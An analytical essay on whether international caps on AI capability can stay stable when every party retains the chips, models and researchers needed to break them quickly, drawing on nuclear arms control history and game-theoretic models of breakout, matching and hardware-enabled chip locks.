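# Mutual latency and the stability of multilateral caps on AI

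## Capability caps, breakout time and the case for a single developer

A capability cap is an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may become, or on the training and research that would make them so. The parties are states in most proposals and companies in a few. They would try to keep all AI systems below a threshold they judge too dangerous to cross for now, such as the ability to give real help in making biological weapons, or to do AI research without people and so build their own successors. No international cap of this kind exists. Much of the argument over whether one could last concerns the fact that the parties would still own nearly everything they need to break it.

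The vocabulary comes from nuclear arms control, where latency describes states that have enrichment plants and trained physicists but no bomb. More generally, a party has latency if it has not crossed the threshold but could do so soon after deciding to. Mutual latency is the condition in which every party to a cap has that ability. A breakout is an attempt, open or secret, to cross the threshold in breach of the cap, and the breakout time runs from the start of the attempt to the crossing. Some people who want limits on AI think mutual latency would make a cap unstable, because any party could cheat quickly. Others think it would make a cap stable, because any party could also respond quickly to cheating by resuming its own development, which is known as matching.

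Suppose two grocers on the same street agree to stay shut on Sundays. Each lives above his shop and could open it an hour after deciding to, so the breakout time is one hour. One Sunday at 8:00, the first grocer starts setting up. The second hears him at 8:20, takes ten minutes to dress and come down, and then needs an hour to set up too. His response time, which is the delay in detecting the breakout plus the delay in starting his own setup, is 30 minutes. The first shop opens at 9:00 and the second at 9:30, so the first grocer has a 30-minute head start.

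The value of a thirty-minute head start depends on when customers shop. If they come all day, the cheat makes a few extra sales but gives up every future Sunday off. If the whole street does its week's shopping at nine sharp, he gets all the sales. In the AI debate, the equivalent of this second case is a decisive lead, a head start long enough for its holder to disable or dominate the others. The response window is the time within which a response can still prevent the loss. The second grocer has most of the morning to respond if customers come all day, but no time if they all come at nine, because he would have to start setting up at the same moment as the cheat.

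For any two parties the relation is:

head start = response time + (breakout time of the party that matches − breakout time of the party that breaks out)

If both parties need six months to cross the cap, and one notices the other's breakout after two months and takes a month to restart, the violator's head start is three months. If the responding party needs nine months to cross, the head start is six months. When the breakout times are equal, their length doesn't affect the head start. A short breakout time still matters, because if a breakout takes less time than its detection, the violator crosses the cap before anyone has begun to respond.

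### What a capped party keeps

A capability cap forbids developing AI beyond a set level, but unless it also restricts the inputs to development, the parties keep their chips, data centres, existing models, researchers and the algorithms those researchers know. To break the cap, a developer would mostly have to resume work, whereas a state that has scrapped its warheads would have to build new ones to rearm.

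Chips and data centres take longest to acquire. A chip factory takes years to build and a large data centre often takes more than a year, so a party that starts from nothing gives plenty of warning. But the chips that train new models are largely the same ones that run existing models for customers, so a government that lets its companies continue selling AI below the threshold has to let them keep those chips.

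Some rough arithmetic shows how much that shortens a breakout. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A hundred thousand of them, running at 40 percent of that rate, perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. They would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days and one of 10^27 in about 290. Ten times as many chips would cut these times to roughly a tenth, so a million could finish the larger run in about a month, or slightly longer because the work doesn't divide perfectly among them. None of these figures is an estimate of the real breakout time, because nobody knows how much computation the dangerous threshold would take.

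A violator also does not have to begin with an untrained model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use software tools or wrapping it in a program that breaks a task into steps. The paper converts each gain into the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched the gain from more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1 percent as much as the original training. The survey relies on published benchmark results rather than new experiments, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to the capability that a cap covers. Still, a model just under the threshold might cross it without a large training run.

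Better algorithms shorten the breakout time even with the same chips. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that pace, two years of research would cut the requirement by a factor of eight and shorten the 290-day run above to about 36 days. A cap that limits the size of training runs but not research therefore gets weaker every month, and the parties would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research too.

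Researchers are the one ingredient that a treaty can hardly lock up. They know things that no paper records, such as why a large run failed and how it was rescued, and they can quickly return to their old jobs. This knowledge would erode over a long cap as people retire and teams break up, so a party that has been honest for ten years may restart more slowly than one that quietly kept a team in practice. The level of the cap matters more than any of this. If it is far above what today's methods can reach, no party is latent, because crossing it would take years of discoveries. But most proposals for a halt soon put the cap just above current models, which makes several parties latent on the day they sign.

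### The argument for one developer

The strongest case against such a cap starts from that signing day. The parties' stated intentions have changed, but each can still do what it could do the week before. If there are five parties, each has its own chips and engineers, and the cap fails if any one party defects. Some parties may also doubt that their own successors in office will feel bound by the cap.

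A short breakout time gives the other parties little warning. If one party can cross the cap in two months and the others need three to be confident of what they have seen, they will detect the violation too late to stop it. They must also agree that the evidence justifies abandoning the treaty, and the violator can delay them for weeks by denying everything.

None of that would defeat a cap if crossing it first brought little advantage. Nuclear arms reductions have survived some cheating because a few dozen hidden warheads don't overturn a balance of thousands. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that the first party to cross an AI cap may gain a decisive lead. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the standard account in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether one project might get so far ahead that it could achieve "complete world domination", and he called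 that position a decisive strategic advantage. Once AI does the work of improving AI, whoever is ahead improves faster, so the lead compounds. A three-month lead amounts to an advantage of about 19 percent if such research doubles a developer's capability every year, but a factor of eight if it doubles capability every month.

Bostrom thought this outcome depended on how quickly AI went from roughly human level to something far beyond it. If the transition took days, one project would probably finish before the next had started. If it took decades, rivals would have time to copy and catch up. If it took months or a few years, he thought either outcome was possible. The case for a single developer therefore depends on a forecast about speed. There is also a separate dispute about how much a head start would help.

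Carl Shulman had applied the same worry to treaties five years earlier, in the conference paper *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009). An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of rounds in which AI designs better AI. If one is possible, states have more to gain from agreeing to hold back, because a careless race endangers all of them, but each also has more to gain from cheating, because the winner might become unassailable.

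The next argument is based on fear and does not require anyone to be greedy. Suppose a government sincerely prefers the cap but thinks there is a probability p that the other side is already cheating. If the loss from coming second is L, its expected loss from staying inside the cap is p × L. If it leaves, it suffers C, the harm of going back to an open race. If it considers domination by a rival fifty times as bad as a renewed race, leaving is the better bet once its suspicion rises above 2 percent, and no inspectorate can promise to keep suspicion that low. This calculation somewhat overstates the case for leaving, because a party that breaks out may still come second and then suffer both harms. The rival does the same calculation, knows that the first government is doing it too, and so has one more reason to suspect cheating.

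Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, states this most directly in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race because "breakout" is "too easy". He argued that the arms reductions of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each, so a crash programme by either could not have put the other at its mercy. In a world with no nuclear weapons, however, the first state to rebuild a few would overmatch everyone. In his view, a cap on AI resembles that world, because if a few months' lead is decisive, the temptation to start a secret programme is too great for any arrangement to survive.

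The remaining option is to remove the rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong with Bostrom and Shulman, presents a simple model of why that might help. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team scores 1 if it wins without disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 minus its enmity, a measure of how much it minds losing.

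In a model of two teams that know each other's capabilities, the team that is behind cuts its safety until winning would be no better for it than letting the leader win, and the leader cuts just enough to stay ahead. The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at its highest, a lead of 0.5 gives an even chance of avoiding disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives one chance in ten. Two equal teams race with no safety, while a team with no rival has no reason to cut safety and keeps it at the maximum. The model shows why people who expect caps to fail would prefer one careful developer to several near-equal ones. It can't show that a monopoly beats a well-kept cap, because it contains no treaties or penalties and assumes that caution always slows development at a fixed rate.

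In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom had already named this end state a singleton, which he described as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or an AI, and it need not originate in an AI laboratory. A single developer is not yet a singleton, but it could become one if its AI were powerful enough. A singleton could end arms races because it would have no rivals. Bostrom also recognised the risk that if a singleton goes bad, nobody outside it can correct it. He is better read as a source of ideas for the single-developer argument than as an advocate of monopoly.

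### A national or an international monopoly

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis argue most plainly for a single developer in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. The consortium they propose would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development.

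A national monopoly differs from a single worldwide developer, though people often defend both in the same terms. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Aschenbrenner also expected a government-led American project, and hoped its lead would be long enough to leave time for safety work. Such a project might end the race among American companies, but it would not end the race with China, which has not agreed to stop. Under the single-developer argument, the project would therefore be another competitor, and would become a monopoly only if it won the race or stopped everyone else by force.

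The international version avoids that, but it still includes a cap. The moratorium protecting the consortium would bind every state and company outside it, and on the first day they would all still have chips and engineers. Hausenloy and his co-authors set aside how states would enforce the moratorium and whether they would accept it. To improve on an ordinary cap, the members would also have to transfer the means of developing dangerous AI to the consortium, whose chips would still be located in some country.

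### Seizure, and the answer of 1946

The host state is the weak point because it controls the roads, the electricity and the police, and can send soldiers into the data centre whenever it decides that the consortium no longer suits it. It would get the chips and perhaps the models. If the consortium had already passed the threshold, the host could cross it just by seizing the models. Its breakout time would be about a day, because it wouldn't have to train a model first, as a state breaking a cap would.

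American planners faced this problem with atomic energy. Early in 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to design a system of international control. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report and released that March, rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors. The consultants thought that as long as nations ran the dangerous activities themselves, rivalry and fear would put more pressure on the inspectors than any technical skill could withstand. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium and run the dangerous plants, leaving only safer work to nations.

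The consultants thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token, unable to defend those plants against the country around them. They relied instead on spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one nation seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs and "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". They also wanted clear danger signals, early enough for other nations to act alone or together. In the terms used here, they wanted everyone to notice any seizure at once and other nations to be able to match it within the response window.

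Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, kept the Authority but changed how its rules would be enforced. He asked for immediate and certain penalties for a list of offences that included seizing the Authority's plants, and he insisted that no state should be able to veto them. Acheson later wrote in *Present at the Creation* (1969) that the language on punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance. His objection has force, because other states can punish a great power only if they are willing to fight it for the sake of a rule, whereas to match it they only have to look after themselves. But matching also requires putting the means of making a bomb on the territory of every host. The UN commission approved a version of Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union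 and Poland abstaining, but negotiations then deadlocked and neither safeguard was ever tried.

The idea carries over to AI fairly well. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, proposed a network of laboratories in several countries under shared governance, partly to avoid a single point of failure. Dispersal is easier than it was with uranium because a model is easy to copy to each site, but chips are expensive, and a site without enough of them could not match what the other sites do. An international monopoly built this way would depend on mutual latency among its own hosts, so its defenders can't also claim that mutual latency always leads to ruin.

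### Talks between the United States and China

No international agreement now caps AI capability, and the nearest approach is a dialogue between the United States and China. The first round took place during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. President Trump immediately ruled out a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claiming a lead of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The next round was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but no public account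 of the meeting or its results seems to have followed. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. That understanding concerns the use of AI rather than its capability, and it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gave as a reason, in remarks reported by VOA, that the United States is ahead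 but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up.

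## The case that mutual latency deters breakout

McGuire gave China's closeness to the United States in AI as a reason not to expect a treaty. Once a treaty exists, the same closeness may help it last. If a rival can catch up within months, a party that breaks out gains only a few months' lead and loses a cap it may have preferred to keep. This argument doesn't depend on the parties being honest or on anyone punishing them for cheating.

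The idea comes from an older problem, which was how a world that had abolished nuclear weapons could stop someone from rebuilding them.

### Deterrence without weapons

Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, argued in a 1962 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", that governments in a disarmed world could still deter one another because they would keep the ability to rearm. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) repeated a comparison he had first made in 1976 with Switzerland, which doesn't really have an army but "could have one tomorrow if it decided today". In this sense, whether a country has the bomb depends on how many weapons it could produce and by when. Former nuclear powers could deter rearmament by letting it be known that they would promptly rearm too. They would need trained people,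 laboratories and material in good enough order to move fast, and Schelling expected the result to be a nervous world.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had reached a similar view of arms control treaties that left both superpowers with large arsenals. Christopher Ford's *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), a history of the idea by a former American arms control official, quotes Kahn's argument that a "mobilization base", the industry that lets a country arm quickly, could make breakout "unprofitable".

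Jonathan Schell, a writer and disarmament campaigner, extended the argument to a world with no nuclear weapons in *The Abolition* (1984). He thought earlier plans had failed because they required a world government, which hardly anyone wanted. In his plan, nations would keep to abolition without a world police force because each knew that a breakdown "would be to no one's advantage", as The New York Review of Books quotes the book. If one power suddenly built up weapons to dominate the rest, the threatened nations would build up too, and everyone would be back in the balance of terror they had left. Schell wanted this prospect to deter the first build-up, so that "factory would deter factory", as Ford quotes him. The treaty would therefore allow considerable preparations for making nuclear weapons and hold each country at a defined state of readiness.

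Schell's critics doubted that the factories could work fast enough. In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, a reader who defended the book estimated that rearming would take about a month. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, replied that no country could do it that quickly once it had got rid of everything it had. The deterrent depends on countries being able to rearm as quickly as planned. If a country believes it can rearm in one month but needs twelve, a cheat gets eleven months more than the treaty's designers allowed for.

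Schell thought the great powers' only remedy for a broken abolition agreement was to return to nuclear arms. If Russia broke the agreement, he wrote in *The Power of Abolition*, the United States could do nothing else to stop it.

Michael Mazarr, a security analyst, wanted to keep much more of the hardware. He took up the idea in an article, *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (Mazarr, 1995), and edited a book on it two years later. Governments would take the warheads off their missiles and store the parts separately. According to Ford, who quotes the book at length, they would keep enough missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads to rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. These virtual arsenals would deter breakout, but Mazarr also expected them to serve some of the main purposes of real ones, such as deterring an attack, so the parts had to survive and be quick to assemble.

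An AI cap would be closer to Mazarr's arrangement than to Schell's, because each party would have all the parts. Readiness would also be cheaper, because chips that serve customers pay for themselves and stay in working order, while a stored warhead earns nothing. But Schell and Mazarr both meant the agreement to settle how ready each country could be. A cap that limits only training does not do this, so one party may be much readier than another.

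Governments already accept a limited form of the idea. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy concluded that better weapons factories would let the United States keep fewer spare warheads. Ford, who presented the Bush administration's version of the policy in 2007, counts this as a case of potential weapons replacing actual ones. It is weak evidence about a world without nuclear weapons, since the United States still had thousands of warheads to fall back on.

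Mutual latency is attractive partly because each state relies on itself. James Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, points out that the idea rests on the same self-help reasoning that people usually use to argue against disarmament. A government that trusts no other state can still sign a cap if it is confident that it could catch up with one that broke out.

### The same argument for AI

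Suppose one of two latent parties secretly starts a training run that would take it across the threshold. After some delay the other notices, restarts its own programme and crosses a little later.

If the head start falls short of a decisive lead, the violator gains only a small lead in an open race that it could have started at any time by leaving the treaty. A party that foresees this and prefers the cap to such a race will not violate the cap.

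Under mutual latency, the other parties threaten to match a violator, which would soon remove the advantage it sought from being alone above the threshold. Sanctions or an attack instead have to impose a loss that outweighs the violator's gain. The violator may be able to withstand that loss, and the punisher has to pay for the sanctions or attack and keep its allies together.

A rival's ability to match a breakout deters it mainly by leaving the violator little to gain. The violator also ends up worse off than it was under the cap, because an open race is dangerous for everyone. Kahn called the prospect of a renewed arms race a penalty for cheating, but the race harms the rival too, so it is a clumsy penalty on its own.

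Mutual latency may also reassure honest parties, in addition to deterring cheating. In the argument from fear, a government might leave the cap over a 2 percent suspicion of cheating because it expects being second to be fifty times as bad as a renewed race. A government confident of catching up has less to fear from being second. If it expected a loss only twice as bad as a renewed race, it could tolerate a suspicion of up to 50 percent and wait for evidence.

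### How long the head start lasts

The table applies the head-start formula to several pairs of breakout times, counting months from the day the breakout begins. It assumes two months to detect the breakout and one month to restart, so the rival always restarts at the end of month 3. All the figures are illustrative, not estimates of how long any real developer would need.

| Violator's breakout time | Rival's breakout time | Violator crosses | Rival crosses | Head start |
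|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | month 6 | month 9 | 3 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | month 2 | month 5 | 3 months |
| 6 months | 10 months | month 6 | month 13 | 7 months |
| 10 months | 6 months | month 10 | month 9 | none |
| 6 months | 24 months | month 6 | month 27 | 21 months |

The six-month and two-month breakouts between equals produce the same head start, but the longer one gives the parties a chance to call the race off. When a breakout takes six months, the rival restarts while the violator is still three months short of the threshold. The violator can see that it won't be alone, and both can still stop. When a breakout takes two months, the violator reaches the threshold on the day the rival first notices, before the rival has restarted.

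If the violator needs six months and the rival needs ten, and the rival restarts in month 3, the violator crosses the threshold seven months ahead. Four of those months come from the difference in how long the two parties need, so better inspection can't remove them. If the slower party cheats, the faster one restarts in month 3 and still crosses a month earlier. The slower party therefore has reason to be honest, while the faster one has more reason to cheat.

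The last row shows why defenders of latency worry about treaties that disarm too thoroughly. Suppose both parties promise to scrap their chips, so that each would need two years to rebuild and retrain. If both do, a party that later cheats still gains only three months, and its rival has almost two years of warning. But if one party hides enough chips to cross in six months, its head start is 21 months, so scrapping chips makes a hidden stock far more valuable. The argument is therefore for roughly equal latency, because a party that gives up its own can't match a rival.

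### When compliance pays

The arithmetic so far gives the length of the lead. To find out whether a party would cheat to get it, one also has to know how it values four outcomes:

- T, the value of breaking out when the rival doesn't answer in time
- C, the value of mutual restraint
- R, the value of an open race
- S, the value of waiting while the rival advances

A cap faces trouble when T > C > R > S. Both parties then prefer the cap to the race, but if neither can detect what the other is doing, each does better by advancing, whether or not the other does, and they end up in the race. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

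Matching changes the result. Let q be the chance that the rival answers in time, so that the violator gets R instead of T. Cheating is then worth q × R + (1 − q) × T on average, and compliance is worth C. Compliance pays at least as well when

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The numerator is what a violator gains over the cap if it cheats successfully, and the denominator is what it loses if the rival matches it. "In time" means within the response window, so a response that comes after the violator has won doesn't count towards q, even if it was certain to come.

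In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assigns illustrative values to the four outcomes, then asks how much monitoring a cap would need. He gives survival a value of 1 and full strategic control a further 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out unanswered. He sets the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both hold back, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. He then subtracts 0.8 for a country that advances and 0.2 for one that holds back. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country. The same method gives 3.2 for breaking out unanswered, 1.0 for racing and 0.6 for holding back while the other country breaks out.

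The chance of a timely response needed to deter breakout is then 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32 percent. The figure is low because the violator risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7. But at 32 percent, a party that broke out anyway would get away with it about two times in three. The cap would hold against a government that weighs the odds as assumed in the model, but could easily fail against one that is reckless or underestimates its chance of being caught.

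Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. If control is worth 10 instead of 4, the required chance rises to 54 percent. It stays below 70 percent however much control is worth, because Gan assumes that a country inside the cap still holds half of that control. A government that expects its half to shrink over time would need stronger deterrence than this.

The threat also depends on S, although S does not appear in the condition. After a breakout, the rival has to prefer racing to standing by, so R must exceed S, as it does by 0.4 in Gan's example. The open race therefore has to be bad enough to deter the violator but still good enough for the rival to choose it. If the race were worth only 0.5, the required chance of a timely answer would fall to 26 percent, but the rival would prefer to stand by, and the threat would not deter a violator who knew that.

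Even when the condition holds, a party that expects the other to advance should still advance. The game is then a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Both restraint and racing can be stable. Matching can keep two parties within a cap they both trust, but it doesn't create that trust by itself.

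### Aarne and Petrie's model

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar condition in a different way. They study a proposed kind of AI chip with a second, tamper-resistant processor attached. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been computing and could block some computations.

Their model has two states or blocs, each of which can keep to an agreement or secretly violate it. Once one detects a violation by the other, it abandons the agreement too, and the race begins. The race ends either with one side dominant or with a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. Four quantities decide what each side does:

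- U(C), the value of keeping the agreement, which they set at 1
- U(W), the value of winning the race without a catastrophe
- P(doom), the chance that the race ends in catastrophe
- P(W|D), the chance that the first side to defect goes on to win, provided there is no catastrophe

Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. If detection is fast, the first to defect has hardly any advantage and P(W|D) is close to 0.5. If the defector builds up a long lead before anyone notices, it may be much higher. The agreement is stable when

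U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10 percent. The agreement then holds as long as the defector's chance of winning is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74 percent. A government would have to put its odds of winning at almost three to one before defecting looked worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie think detection could be fast enough to make such odds very unlikely.

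The result depends heavily on both inputs. Putting other values into the same inequality gives the following ceilings on the defector's chance of winning. If the chance is above the ceiling, the agreement is not stable.

| U(W) | P(doom) 5% | P(doom) 10% | P(doom) 25% | P(doom) 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 84% | 89% | no limit | no limit |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 89% | no limit |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 67% | 100% |
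| 3 | 35% | 37% | 44% | 67% |

Where the ceiling is below 50 percent, the agreement fails even if defecting first brings no advantage, because each side would rather take an even chance at domination than keep what it has. Faster detection only reduces the head start from defecting first, so it can't preserve a cap between such governments. Where the table shows no limit, P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), and the race is so dangerous that even certain victory wouldn't justify it.

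The result therefore depends a good deal on setting U(W) at 1.5, which Aarne and Petrie describe as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would have a U(W) between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep its position would be near 1. Many governments are probably closer to the second kind, but a cap has to survive changes of leadership, and one leader of the first kind is enough to break it.

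They base the 10 percent figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They go above 5 percent because an uncoordinated race should be riskier than AI development in general, and because the survey may have missed lesser catastrophes such as a great-power war. They also argue that governments which saw little risk would not have wanted a cap. That argument is fair when the cap is signed but weaker ten years later, when a new government may have concluded that the danger was exaggerated.

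They acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic, since most governments would rather lose to other people than have AI destroy everyone. Correcting this makes cheating more attractive. If losing the race is worth half as much as keeping the agreement, the 74 percent ceiling in their example falls to 61 percent. The model also ignores that a defector with a long lead could spend part of it on safety, reducing the risk of catastrophe. They concede that, at a high enough risk, this omission leads to the impossible conclusion that no advantage, however large, could tempt anyone. They still expect their basic conclusions to hold in a more sophisticated model.

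The same inequality determines whether a state would join. A country that already leads may have a better than even chance of winning without cheating. With an 80 percent chance and the other values from the example, racing is worth 1.08 against 1 for the agreement, so the leader would stay out. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind could instead offer concessions, which in this case would need to be worth a little over 8 percent of the agreement's value.

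The model doesn't measure leads in months, so it can't show directly what a three-month head start would do. But it implies that, between two equal parties with Aarne and Petrie's preferences, mutual latency deters breakout if a three-month lead raises the violator's chance of winning from 50 percent to less than 74 percent.

### Locks on the chips

Making a cap hard to leave seems an obvious way to prevent cheating, and the chips in Aarne and Petrie's proposal could do this. In what they call a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size without safety checks. They would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large majority, had signed them cryptographically. A government that changed its mind would need to defeat the locks or make new chips without them, which would give others more time to react than if it could simply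 order its data centres to ignore the cap.

Under the alternative, a verification-based agreement, the chips only report how they have been used. Any party could break the rules at any time, and the others would respond by breaking them too. Aarne and Petrie think this looser agreement would probably be the more stable of the two.

When one state breaks its locks, the locks on the honest party's chips delay its response. Suppose one state spends years secretly finding a way to unlock its chips and then uses it. The other state detects the violation, but its own chips are still locked and it hasn't done the years of work needed to unlock them, so it takes longer to restart. If it needs two months to detect the breakout and six more to free its chips, a lead that would have been three months becomes eight. The violator could also refuse to sign new rules that would release everyone else's chips,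 in which case the treaty would protect its lead.

Under a verification-based agreement, the party that detects a breakout can restart as soon as it decides to, which keeps P(W|D) close to 0.5 and leaves less reason to cheat.

Locks have real advantages, which Aarne and Petrie list. If a violator had to tamper with its chips one at a time, its breakout would be slow and small. The serious danger is a software flaw that unlocks a very large number of chips at once, which is hard to rule out. Locks would also prevent a sudden collapse. Under a verification-based agreement, all the parties would still have a lot of unrestricted computing power, and if the agreement failed, they could immediately use all of it for methods the agreement had forbidden. The race that followed might be more dangerous than one that had never stopped. In the model, this danger raises P(doom), which makes cheating less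 attractive but also makes any failure of deterrence worse.

Aarne and Petrie identify one case in which the locked agreement would be better. If a party could gain a decisive lead or do catastrophic damage by breaking the rules for a very short time, the freedom to respond would be useless. They thought that with near-real-time monitoring, the party would have to complete the decisive act within perhaps a few hours, and in April 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible. The estimate assumes that the breakout happens on monitored chips. A secret data centre full of unmonitored chips would give its owner much longer.

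Their preference for the looser agreement therefore depends on which failure they judge more likely. Having no locks is safer if the locks would probably fail for one side only, but the parties need them despite that risk if a breakout could succeed before anyone had time to respond.

### What repeated play adds

Gan's game and Aarne and Petrie's model each examine a single decision whether to comply or cheat. Parties to a real cap would make that decision repeatedly, and a party that cheated would risk losing the benefits of all later rounds.

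Suppose a party counts the next round at a fraction d of the present one. If it cheats and nobody answers in time, it gets T once. The others find out by the next round and race from then on, so it gets R in every later round. If it complies, it gets C each time. Compliance pays when

d ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

This is the same fraction as before, about 32 percent if we read Gan's four values as payoffs for each round. A party that did not fear a timely response would still comply if it valued the next round about a third as much as the present one.

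The two deterrents can also work together. If the next round counts for a quarter as much as this one, a 10 percent chance of a timely response is enough to deter breakout, although neither would be enough alone. Slow inspectors are more useful than they appear in the single-round model, because a cheat who is discovered late still loses the future benefits of the cap.

Repetition also allows milder responses. In Aarne and Petrie's model any detected violation ends the agreement, though they recognise that real violations would range from a refused inspection to a secret data centre. Parties that expect to deal with each other for years can answer a small violation with a small one of their own, and return to compliance when the other side does. They can also allow for mistakes. If each year brings a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and every alarm ends the cap for good, the cap has only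 a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could recover if the violation hadn't produced too large an advantage and the offender accepted more intrusive inspections for a time. Trust would be hard to rebuild, since one hidden data centre suggests there may be others.

The prospect of rivals matching a breakout can deter a government only if it expects to deal with those rivals afterwards. If cheating would gain it just a few months' advantage, that prospect can restrain it for as long as the cap lasts. But it won't be deterred if it expects to disable its rivals during those months, because they could not match it later.

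## The case that mutual latency restarts the race

A party can use its latency even if no one has cheated. If it can restart within a month of detecting a breakout, it can also restart because it fears one, and a rival in the same position may do the same. Critics of latent deterrence think two parties that both prefer a cap could end up in the race it was meant to prevent.

Schelling had helped to start the idea, but he came to worry about this himself. In his 2009 essay, he imagined the United States, Russia, China, Israel and up to a dozen other countries with hair-trigger plans to rebuild nuclear weapons, regular drills, and one another's nuclear facilities already chosen as targets. Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, he wrote, and "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt". He had found little analysis that openly questioned total abolition, and cited Charles Glaser's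 "The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited" (2008) as one exception.

Ford (2011), in *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, admitted that he had been more optimistic before he studied the idea closely. He still thought it useful for reducing large arsenals, but much more problematic in a world where former nuclear powers all stood ready to rebuild from nothing.

Much of the criticism concerns crisis stability, which exists when nobody has a reason to move first in a crisis. According to a chapter by Acton on the Carnegie Endowment's website (2013), Schelling was the first to set out the theory at length, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

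### The slower party starts first

Ford argued that in a crisis, a country that expects to rebuild more slowly than its rival has reason to start earlier. Suppose again that one party needs six months to cross the threshold, the other needs ten, and the response time is three. In quiet times the slower party has no reason to break out. But if it believes the race is about to begin anyway, it will finish seven months behind if it waits for the other to start, and only one month behind if it starts now. The faster party also has reason to start first, because doing so keeps its lead at seven months instead of one.

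The usual model for this is the summer of 1914. Germany's Schlieffen Plan required its army to reach its main objectives before Russia finished mobilising, so, as Ford describes it, any power's decision to mobilise was in effect a decision for total war. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pointed out that a country got ready for war by the same steps it would take to start one. The same is true of a large training run, because gathering chips and recalling engineers looks much the same whether a party means to match a breakout or begin one.

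Ford also saw a disadvantage in slow rearmament. The longer weapons take to prepare, the earlier leaders in a crisis have to begin, which leaves them less time before they feel forced to do something that alarms the other side. Ford made this point about missiles taken off alert, but it applies to AI too. A ten-month breakout time gives the other party more warning, but a government that fears a war next year may feel it has to start training now.

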